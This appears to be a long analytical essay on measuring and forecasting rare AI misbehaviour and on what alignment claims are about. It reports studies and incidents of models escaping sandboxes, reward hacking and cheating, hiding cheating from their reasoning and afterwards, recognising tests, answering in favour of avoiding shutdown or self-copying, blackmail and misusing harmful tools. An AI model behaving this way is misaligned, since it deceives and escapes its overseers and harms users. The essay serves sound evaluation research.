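Razeghi puts a limit on how far the results can diverge. If P is the joint distribution of prompts and the model's own answers, Q is the joint distribution of the same prompts and stored answers, and every answer has a harm score between 0 and L, then

| average harm under P − average harm under Q | ≤ 2L · TV(P, Q)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for scores that are never negative. A model rarely reproduces a stored answer word for word, so for long answers TV is usually close to 1. The bound then allows a gap of any size, though the actual gap may be small.

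The formula is also an imperfect model of real tests, because the average harm under Q depends only on the stored answers, so every model would get the same score. Real off-policy tests measure how a model ranks the stored answers, which depends on its weights. But that ranking is weak evidence of what the model writes when it generates freely. Suppose a model gives a stored refusal a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and a stored harmful answer 10⁻⁴². The refusal is 100 times as likely, but the model will practically never write either. Nearly all its probability is on other texts, which could be refusals, questions or harmful answers in different words.

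### What a thousand clean runs show

Suppose an evaluator has generated 1,000 on-policy runs and found no case of some harmful behavior. If the behavior has probability p in each independent run, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior never appears in 1,000 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 0.3%, because at any higher rate, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no occurrences. For other numbers of runs, n, the bound is roughly 3/n.

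| True rate | Chance that 1,000 runs miss it | Expected cases in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 100 |

An evaluator would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 runs. At that scale, the judge's errors matter too. If an automated judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless runs, a million runs would produce about 1,000 false flags along with the ten real cases, and someone would have to review the flagged runs to find the real ones.

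The calculation also assumes independent runs, each with a newly drawn prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 always triggers the behavior and the others never do. An evaluator who runs a thousand random prompts once each will almost certainly see the behavior, but one who runs ten random prompts 100 times each will miss it 90% of the time, because they have tested only ten prompts.

An average rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every prompt has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, or that one prompt in 100,000 produces it every time. Ordinary users would see about the same number of cases either way. But in the second situation, someone who finds such a prompt can produce the behavior at will.

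### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues handle this difference by measuring the risk of each query separately. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a sampled reply to it shows the behavior. A query that doesn't produce the behavior in its first few attempts can still have an elicitation probability of, say, 0.004, which a pass-or-fail result would not show.

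Their question is how bad things will get when a product receives far more queries than the developer tested. They forecast three quantities for n queries in deployment:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries;
- the behavior frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5;
- the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each query once.

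If the elicitation probabilities of n queries are p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk, meaning the probability that at least one query elicits the behavior, is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ). It can be high even when each query looks safe. For 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behavior, it is about 63%.

All three depend mostly on the riskiest queries, which a small test set is unlikely to contain. To estimate them, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the tiny values. They then assume that, for the highest scores,

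log(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The theory allows three general shapes for the far end of a distribution, and one of them, the Gumbel shape, gives this straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to rarer queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves as the queries become ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A behavior that the developer would almost certainly not have seen in testing would then appear in one of every ten replies to the riskiest of those 100,000 queries.

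To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the measured values for much larger sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The comparison method fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

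| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Jones and colleagues call the forecasts high-quality. The forecasts are clearly better than the alternative, but their average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. For worst-query risk, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The errors leaned in the safer direction, with only 34% of the forecasts too low, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

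These results use the probability of a fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes only one pass to compute. The more realistic experiment sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for the keyword. The highest scores still often fell roughly on a line. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed one half.

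Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their worst-case forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match behavior on open-ended tasks, and the first-token studies support this concern.

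The largest deployments in these tests were about 1,000 times the size of the test set, but a popular product can receive billions of queries. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which can fail because attackers adapt their queries to the model and users find new uses for it. The forecast would miss a behavior that depends on a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase, if no test query came near the trigger, because the top ten scores would reflect a different kind of risk.

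### Rare outputs that depend on the input

With greedy decoding, each prompt gives one fixed result, so a rare behavior has to come from rare inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) study a simplified version of this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They draw random inputs from a precisely defined distribution, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and estimate how often a chosen token gets the highest logit.

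The networks tested have one, two or four layers, so they are small enough to run on about 4.3 billion inputs to find each token's true probability. The tokens chosen have true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the network only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the rare event is more common and then corrects for the change. If a triggering input is 10,000 times more likely under the new distribution, each hit counts as 1/10,000 of a hit. The correction makes the estimate right on average, as long as the new distribution can produce every triggering input.

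Another method estimates how often a model would produce a given token without searching for inputs that trigger it. It records the network's final vectors for ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 vectors into about 4.3 billion, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

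Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by recombination. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods like recombination because finding an input that triggers the behavior can be infeasible. In an extreme case, where a network computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A model that behaves well in testing but changes its behavior when it detects some sign of real deployment might pose a similar problem, because evaluators might be unable to guess that sign.

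Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reported that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so returns an estimate of exactly zero. They also noted that Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

Their own method splits one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If one vector in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds, the probability of passing all six is 10⁻⁶, and each step needs only a moderate number of samples. This method usually beat the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A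 developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate, though perhaps not if it has few staff to investigate alarms.

So far these methods estimate the probability of a single greedily decoded token in small networks, and it is far from clear how to extend them to an agent that takes hundreds of actions. Wu and Hilton's setting assigns probabilities only to the model's inputs, not to its choices. Jones and colleagues' method covers both inputs and choices but has to assume how the tail of the distribution continues.

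### What a published rate depends on

The rates that developers and testers publish for current models are mostly between 1% and 80%, where counting works well. Their difficulty is what they average over. Such a rate estimates

Σ w(c) · P(judge finds the behavior | context c, weights, decoder, scaffold, environment)

where the sum runs over the starting contexts in the test and w(c) is the share of runs that begin from context c. Changing any of these can change the rate.

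The 3.1% rate for Claude Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's weakened sandbox measures the model's behavior when breaking the rules is both possible and useful, a situation that should be much less common in ordinary work. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic used more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping, so behaving honestly usually meant failing the task.

With one run for each of 1,800 independent scenarios, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points. That is too wide to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was 3.3%, but the drop from Mythos 5.1's 21% is far too large to be chance.

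The results for Mythos 5.1 also show how much the conditions matter. When Anthropic monitored the model, it found one group of unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The two figures differ by a factor of over 2,000, but they cover different actions and have different denominators, since one scenario can include many completions.

How often a model behaves in a given way can also depend on its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are one underlying model with different safeguards, as their predecessors were. A rate measured for one may therefore not hold for the other.

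Gray Swan's figures have a different structure. Its benchmark measures reward hacking, which Gray Swan (2026) describes as exploiting weaknesses in the objectives or the scoring without completing the intended task. There are only 25 scenarios, so a single case in one pass through them would already be 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% therefore requires at least five runs per scenario. (The company's press release gives a range of 0.7 to 9.5% for the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, slightly different from the press reports.)

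Running the same 25 scenarios more times makes the average more precise, but it doesn't test the model in new situations. Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% cheating rate could mean that it cheats in about one in 25 runs of every scenario, or that it cheats almost every time in one scenario and hardly ever in the others. A customer would want to know which, and publishing the rate for each scenario would show it.

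A second benchmark, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, gives different numbers for the same model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench.

| Test | What counts | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | 3.3% |
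| Gray Swan's reward hacking benchmark | Getting a good result without doing the intended task | 4.1% |
| CheatBench | Taking various shortcuts to reach the objective | 11% |

The rankings also differ. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. TechRadar reports that four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test. The two tests may have covered different model versions, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 11% is hard to explain if 4.1% is a fixed property of the model. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's researchers, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. If so, the rate also depends on how the task is worded.

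A tool's name can change how often a model misuses it. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a benchmark in which the safe way to do a task keeps failing while a harmful shortcut works. Giving the harmful tool an innocent name raised the misuse rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the model still received a description of the consequences. The misuse rate of OpenAI's o3 could be reported as 2.2%, 10.5% or 40.3%, depending on whether the test used no pressure, maximum pressure, or maximum pressure and an innocent name for the harmful tool.

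Sampling error matters more when models have similar rates. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests, based on 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. If the runs are treated as independent, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is probably too large to be due to chance.

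AISI found that the models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked afterwards, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Asking the models would take much less work, but a rate based on their confessions, or on intentions stated in the chain of thought, would be too low, perhaps by different amounts for different models.

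### When the model suspects a test

All these rates come from tests, and a model that recognizes a test may act differently. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a related figure from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audits, an investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

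cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, in either direction or size. The effect on a measured rate could be large. If the model suspects a test in a share s of runs, then

measured rate = s · (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) · (rate when not suspicious)

Suppose, for illustration, that the 43% rate of suspicion also applied to the sandbox test, in which the model broke the rules in 3.1% of runs. Its rate of rule-breaking in the runs without suspicion could then be anywhere from zero, if it broke the rules only when suspicious, to 5.4% (3.1 / 0.57), if it never broke them when suspicious. If the model were suspicious in 90% of runs, the upper limit would rise to 31%. The more often a model suspects a test, the less precisely we can infer from the measured rate how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

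Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behavior. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 treated real systems as part of a simulation, which may have made reckless actions seem harmless. If so, a model could act recklessly more often in tests than in real use.

Comparing runs in which the model suspects the scenario is artificial with runs in which it doesn't wouldn't show whether suspicion makes the behavior more or less common, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also offer the strongest temptations. Researchers need to vary the suspicion while keeping the task the same. Anthropic came close to this when it added signs of a real internet connection to the Mythos 5 transcript, which changed what the model acknowledged but not how often it acted outside the exercise.

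## Which object alignment claims are about

Two evaluators can agree on every measured rate and still disagree about whether a model is aligned, because they may mean different things by "the model". It can mean the function that training produced, the distribution of its runs, or the assistant that answers users. There is a good case for each, but no single object fits every claim about alignment. If a model only produces text, its next-token function and decoder determine the probability of everything it does, so in one sense there is nothing else to align. That argument fails when the text causes actions in the world. Even where it holds, knowing that the function determines a behavior doesn't explain the behavior.

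### What training scores and what it changes

Both main kinds of training change only the weights, and so only the next-token function. They differ in what they score.

Pretraining, the first phase, scores the model's predictions of existing text, most of it by people. By the chain rule, the losses for the individual tokens add up to

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = −log P(x₁ … xₙ)

so scoring the tokens one at a time amounts to scoring the probability of the whole text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) goes further. It shows, for recurrent networks, that minimizing the next-token loss gives models whose output is statistically indistinguishable from the training text over many tokens at once. A theorem about a minimized loss doesn't guarantee that training gets there, and Bachmann and Nagarajan found next-token predictors that failed on the very kind of puzzle they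 had practiced.

Reinforcement learning scores complete runs that the model itself has generated. If R(y) is the score of a run y from a starting context c, training tries to raise the average score

J = Σ P(y | c) · R(y)

and the direction in which it moves the weights is

∇J = Σ P(y | c) · R(y) · Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The score R applies to the whole run, but the last factor consists of next-token probabilities. In the four-text example, the undesired act occurs exactly when the first token is B, which has a probability of 40%. If runs with the act score −1 and all others score 0, the average score is −0.4. Its derivative with respect to B's logit is −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24, so training lowers the probability of B.

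The two methods also cover different contexts. Pretraining averages over partial texts that people wrote, and reinforcement learning over partial texts that the model wrote. In contexts that neither covers, the model's behavior depends on how it generalizes.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an account of this generalization in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict a story about two rivals for a job, a network needs some model of what each rival wants, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many people and characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each example in this later training is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

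A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the network initially gives a 95% probability that the Assistant is careful and 5% that it is malicious. A careful programmer adds an unrequested security hole to a program 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of an unrequested hole, the probability of a malicious Assistant is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or 72%. But if the user explicitly asked for insecure code, perhaps for a security class, a careful programmer would supply it 90% of the time and a malicious one 95%. The same code then leaves the probability of a malicious Assistant at about 5%.

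Training models on insecure code that nobody requested has made them express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Adding an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts prevents this. Marks and colleagues still think the strictest version of the idea, that all later training is just updating on evidence, is somewhat too strong. They cite work in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch, which doesn't look like selecting a character that was already there.

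### The function that every run shares

The next-token function is a natural candidate for what alignment claims are about, because all training ends up in it. A developer trains it once and ships it in every product, so a flaw in it can affect any conversation. For example, "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that removing one direction from the internal vectors of several chat models nearly eliminated refusals.

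The function covers every possible context, and in most of them "aligned" has no obvious meaning. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model continued it with metadata from a programming notebook, as if the sentence had come from such a file. This is a reasonable prediction, but nobody would call it helpful or unhelpful. A function also isn't misaligned because it predicts a villain's lines well when a novelist asks for them. And because the softmax gives every harmful text some probability, no function can guarantee that harmful text is never produced. An alignment claim about the function therefore needs to specify which contexts matter and roughly how much each one matters.

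A defender can accept this and point out that "this medicine is safe" also leaves the dose unstated. Someone who studied only the assistant's replies would also miss some facts about the function. In one test by Marks and colleagues, the user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means a simple probability problem, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, still within the user's message, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

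The researchers repeated the test in 50 versions, using five attractive tasks, five unattractive ones and both assignments of heads and tails. Sonnet 4.5 gave the preferred outcome a substantially higher probability, while its pretrained version typically gave it around 50%. Training on the assistant's replies had therefore changed the model's predictions of what a user would report about a coin.

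### Distributions and single runs

Statements about what a model tends to do are more naturally about the run distribution. Reinforcement learning raises the average score of runs drawn from that distribution, and every published misbehavior rate is an estimate of how often some kind of misbehavior occurs in them. Engineers similarly describe brakes and light bulbs by how often they fail under stated conditions.

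A model has a separate run distribution for every starting context and decoder setting, so "the model's run distribution" is ambiguous until both are specified. Researchers can usually specify them, and a rate stated with its conditions is a clear claim. The objection that individual runs cause harm, rather than the distribution, is harder to answer. If a model blackmails people in 1% of runs, all of the harm occurs in those runs, and the average matters little to the person who receives the threat.

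Victims, courts and accident investigators deal with single runs. The 15 computer systems that installed the malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 did so because of what happened in one run, and to learn how it happened, an investigator has to reconstruct that run step by step. But one run gives little evidence about others. If an evaluator picks a single run at random and it contains some act, the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the rate of that act extends from 5% to 100%. In practice the uncertainty is greater, because investigators usually hear of a run because it went wrong, and such a run could have been one in ten or one in ten million.

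One bad run is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something, though no number of good runs can prove it. A single run also contains details that an average leaves out, such as a warning the model read just before it acted. The two objects are therefore useful for different questions, and treating only one as the real subject of alignment would leave some of those questions unanswered.

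### The character in the conversation

Most users would say that they are talking to Claude or ChatGPT, and they don't mean a function or a distribution. Several philosophers and AI researchers think this view has some merit.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) favors the simulator picture, which it takes from the pseudonymous writer janus. In this picture, the network is like a law of physics for text, governing how any text and the characters in it develop. Physical laws govern the movements of honest people and thieves alike, but are not themselves honest or dishonest. Calling the next-token function deceptive would likewise confuse the law with something it governs.

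In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, similarly concludes that a user talks to a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out three alternatives. He rejects the abstract model because weights are only numbers and do nothing until a machine runs them. He rejects a single machine because providers spread a conversation over several machines and serve many conversations on each. He also rejects a virtual copy of the model that moves from machine to machine, because a provider can switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to end the conversation partner's existence.

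Chalmers avoids the question of whether such a thread has a mind by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can successfully interpret its behavior by attributing that belief to it, whatever goes on inside. Chalmers accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets this standard. The low standard is useful for alignment claims because an evaluator can test a claim such as "the assistant is trying to please the user" without settling any question about consciousness.

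The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. A data center in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation, another in Virginia the next, and a third in Texas the one after that, with only a written record connecting them. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* answers with the example of an online shopping cart. Many machines around the world maintain the cart, but it is still real and persistent, and a customer can fill and empty it.

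Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that Birch is looking in the wrong place. They say a character is a pattern in the exchange between user and network, so it can survive a change of network, just as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives a change in who plays the role. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a regularity that can be described more briefly than by listing every detail. On this view, something has beliefs and wishes if attributing them to it is the best short way to predict its behavior. Keeling and Street argue only for what follows from this view, not for the view itself.

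Keeling and Street's argument depends on two comparisons. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, has no mind, because imagining that it has wishes predicts nothing about it that pushes and gravity don't. Two people who separately guessed what Wilson wanted would have no reason to agree, but if they guessed what an LLM character wanted, they could use its answers to correct their guesses. The harder comparison is with a queen played by someone in a game of *Dungeons & Dragons*. Her wishes are predictable too, but Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because the player's mind explains everything she does, as well as the moments when the player drops the role. To treat an LLM character differently, they need to show that no mind in the network plays the character.

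Their evidence for this is thin. They argue that no single network is responsible for a whole conversation, and they cite Marks and colleagues, who observed that models produce things like notebook metadata outside a chat. But the same researchers also found the assistant's apparent preferences in a user's report of a coin flip. The character could be influencing text outside its own turns, or the preferences could come from something in the network that isn't part of the character. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle much.

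For alignment, the existence of a mind matters less than whether the character accounts for everything the system does. If it does, Marks and colleagues point out, aligning an AI assistant reduces to giving the Assistant character safe intentions. They describe several ways in which it might not:

- The network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only as long as that serves them. People often picture this as a monster, the shoggoth, behind a friendly mask.
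- A simple mechanism might choose between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch personalities until one held the user's attention, though no single personality had that aim.
- The network might be telling a story in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt. The Assistant would intend nothing of the kind, and examining its intentions at the start would reveal nothing.

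The view at the opposite end is that the network is like an operating system, with no aims of its own, and that only the characters running on it pursue anything. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. They think much more reinforcement learning could create aims outside any character, as it does in game-playing networks that never saw human examples. But they had not noticed the character becoming a worse guide to behavior during 2025, when developers greatly increased this training.

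*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* raises a practical objection. One instruction to play a villain can reverse a character's quasi-beliefs. The essay also suggests alternating between two companies' models at every token. Its author expects the reply would stay coherent but hasn't tried it. If it did, the character would be coherent but couldn't be attributed to either model alone.

The ease of reversing a character weakens claims about a single Assistant more than claims about how often each version appears. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* says later training produces a distribution over possible Assistants, which the conversation and the developer's instructions then narrow down. On that reading, an evaluator checking whether the character is aligned has to estimate a rate by sampling runs, including some in which a user tries to bring out a different character.

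### The deployed system

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, objects to using one name for both the network and the product built around it. The bare model only estimates which words are likely to come next. It may give "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but giving a word a high probability isn't the same as knowing where a country is. Shanahan considers it a category mistake to attribute beliefs to the bare model. Whether the whole system has beliefs is at least a meaningful question, but Shanahan's answer for a simple chatbot was no, because it couldn't compare its words with the world. An agent that opens files, runs tests and reads the error messages comes closer to being able to do this.

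A language model's abilities also depend on the system it is part of. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The paper recommends specifying the software, tools and decoder when describing what a model can do.

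The best-known argument for treating safety as a property of the whole system is about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, consider phishing, in which a criminal's email lures somebody to a harmful web page. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline that includes a link. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model never sees it. Training therefore cannot teach a model to tell such emails from honest ones, so a model that never helped with phishing would have to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

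Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and that deciding which ones requires care. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, think their argument is weaker for problems such as reward hacking, and accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. Cullen's point also concerns where to intervene. Just as a better tire makes a car safer, changing the weights can make a system safer even if only the whole system can be called safe.

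The phishing example also shows how safety differs from alignment. A model that writes a polite email about a deadline does what its developers intend, so the fraud isn't evidence that the model is misaligned. A model that tries to escape whenever it can is misaligned, but it might do no harm on a well-sealed computer. Clean safety records and accidents are facts about the whole system, so using them to judge whether the model is aligned needs further argument.

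Alignment claims about the whole system have a weakness because the system includes so much. A software update can make a claim outdated, and if everything contributes to the outcome, the company that trained the weights may escape responsibility. Comparing models under the same conditions can show how much the model contributes, as when Anthropic put eight models through the same simulated hacking exercise.

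### Does the function settle everything?

One argument would make most of these distinctions unnecessary. The weights determine the next-token function, and that function and the decoder together determine the probability of every run from every context. Because a model's behavior consists entirely of runs, there is nothing further to align once the function and the decoder are right. On this view, tendencies and characters are only loose descriptions of the function.

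For a model that only exchanges text, the argument is sound except for its last clause. Two chat services with the same function, decoder and incoming messages must produce every kind of reply at the same rate, apart from rounding, so neither company can truthfully claim that its assistant is more honest than the other's. The argument also rules out a character that influences replies other than through the probabilities.

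It fails for agents, because their runs also contain events that the network doesn't produce. Suppose an agent that tidies up files deletes the folder named "old" in 10% of runs. At one company the folder contains spare copies, and at another it contains the only copy of the customer records. With the same function, the same decoder and the same text up to the deletion, the agent loses customer data in none of its runs at the first company and in 10% at the second.

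There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to add the scaffold and the environment to the factors that determine behavior. Together, these factors fix the probability of every outcome, but the claim is then about the deployed system. The other is to define alignment by how the model responds in each context. This is sensible, but it brings back the question of which contexts matter. The weights don't determine which product a customer will build, and the product affects how often the model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves only when it finds a password, and then half the time, its overall rate is 0.5% in a product where it finds one in 1% of runs and 10% where it finds one in 20%.

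Even for pure text, it doesn't follow that tendencies and characters are only loose descriptions. A complete account of one 200-token reply in terms of the function would list 50,000 probabilities at each step, or 10 million numbers in total. The single sentence "The assistant doesn't help with weapons" roughly predicts what will happen in thousands of future conversations. Keeling and Street compare this to gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules determine everything, but tracking a group of lit cells as a glider is a better way to predict where it will be in a hundred steps.

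An explanation should also indicate what would happen if things were different. Two models might both blackmail an executive in 30% of runs of one test, one because the emails read like a thriller and the other because it uses any leverage it finds. Rewriting the emails in a duller style would stop the first model but not the second. Their next-token functions must differ somewhere, so it is still true that the function determines the behavior. Nobody can look through the whole function to find the difference, but an evaluator can use a hypothesis about why the model blackmails to decide which emails to write next.

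Explanations in terms of characters also have a weakness, because researchers often propose them only after seeing the behavior. The harmful effects of training on insecure code surprised researchers, and the explanation that the Assistant had become a malicious character came afterwards. But the idea has led to some predictions. It implies that adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text should improve the later assistant, and Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which this happened.

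### Who chose a token with a probability of 40%?

Suppose an agent's message begins with the word "Unless" and goes on to make a threat. The network produced only the probabilities, including 40% for "Unless". A short program written by an engineer drew the word at random, and it could have drawn a different one. It may therefore seem unfair to call the word the model's choice.

The network supplied the 40%, which counts against this excuse. An engineer who writes a decoder to draw words in proportion to their probabilities doesn't determine which words are probable. Similarly, a person who decides to roll a die each morning and steal something on a one or a two is responsible for the thefts. The comparison isn't perfect, because the person chose to use a die and the model didn't choose its decoder, but it does show that chance in the last step doesn't remove responsibility for the odds.

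The probability of the word is also the wrong number to look at. In the following invented example, a model replies to two emails, and each reply can begin with one of three words.

| First word | Probability | Reply to email A contains a threat | Reply to email B contains a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unless" | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| "Before" | 35% | 90% | 2% |
| "Dear" | 25% | 90% | 2% |
| All replies | | 92% | 39% |

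For both emails, the decoder draws "Unless" and a threat follows. With email A, the draw affects little more than the wording, because 90% of the replies that begin differently also contain a threat. With email B, the draw almost entirely determines whether the reply contains a threat. The threat is therefore characteristic of the model's behavior with email A, but with email B it is one of two quite different things the model does. An investigator can tell which case applies only by sampling alternative continuations.

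Responsibility for an output also depends on who set the odds. If an operator raises the temperature until a word that would normally have a probability of 0.1% appears in 5% of replies, much of the responsibility is the operator's. Text inserted from outside isn't the model's at all, though the network processes it in the same way. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the thought with "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous goal in stories about AI. The model was finishing a confession that the researchers had started, and they find it extremely implausible that training had given Claude this goal.

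The meaning of a 40% probability also depends on how the model was trained and how its output is used. If a pretrained model gives "guilty" a probability of 40% after "The jury found the defendant", the number estimates how often such reports continue with that word and is not a judgment about the verdict. If a scaffold executes the model's output, a 40% probability of a delete command means that files are deleted in 40% of runs, whether or not anything in the network resembles a decision.

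### Passes that produce no text

A network also runs without anyone sampling from it. When a user sends a long message, the network processes every token and computes a next-token distribution at each position, but the software discards all of these distributions except the last. During pretraining, the network only predicts existing text. Whether a character exists in these passes depends on what counts as a character.

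If characters are patterns in a conversation, as Keeling and Street hold, then a pass that adds nothing to the conversation adds nothing to the character. On Chalmers's account of threads, such a pass could still contribute, since reading the user's message is part of the step that produces the reply. One could also hold that a character exists wherever the network computes what that character would do. A single pass might then contain several characters, one for each likely continuation, and the decoder's draw would only determine which one's words appear in the text. The opposite view, that a character exists only once the decoder has drawn its words, avoids this multiplicity. But it oddly implies that two passes with identical computations could differ in whether a character was present because of a random number generated afterwards.

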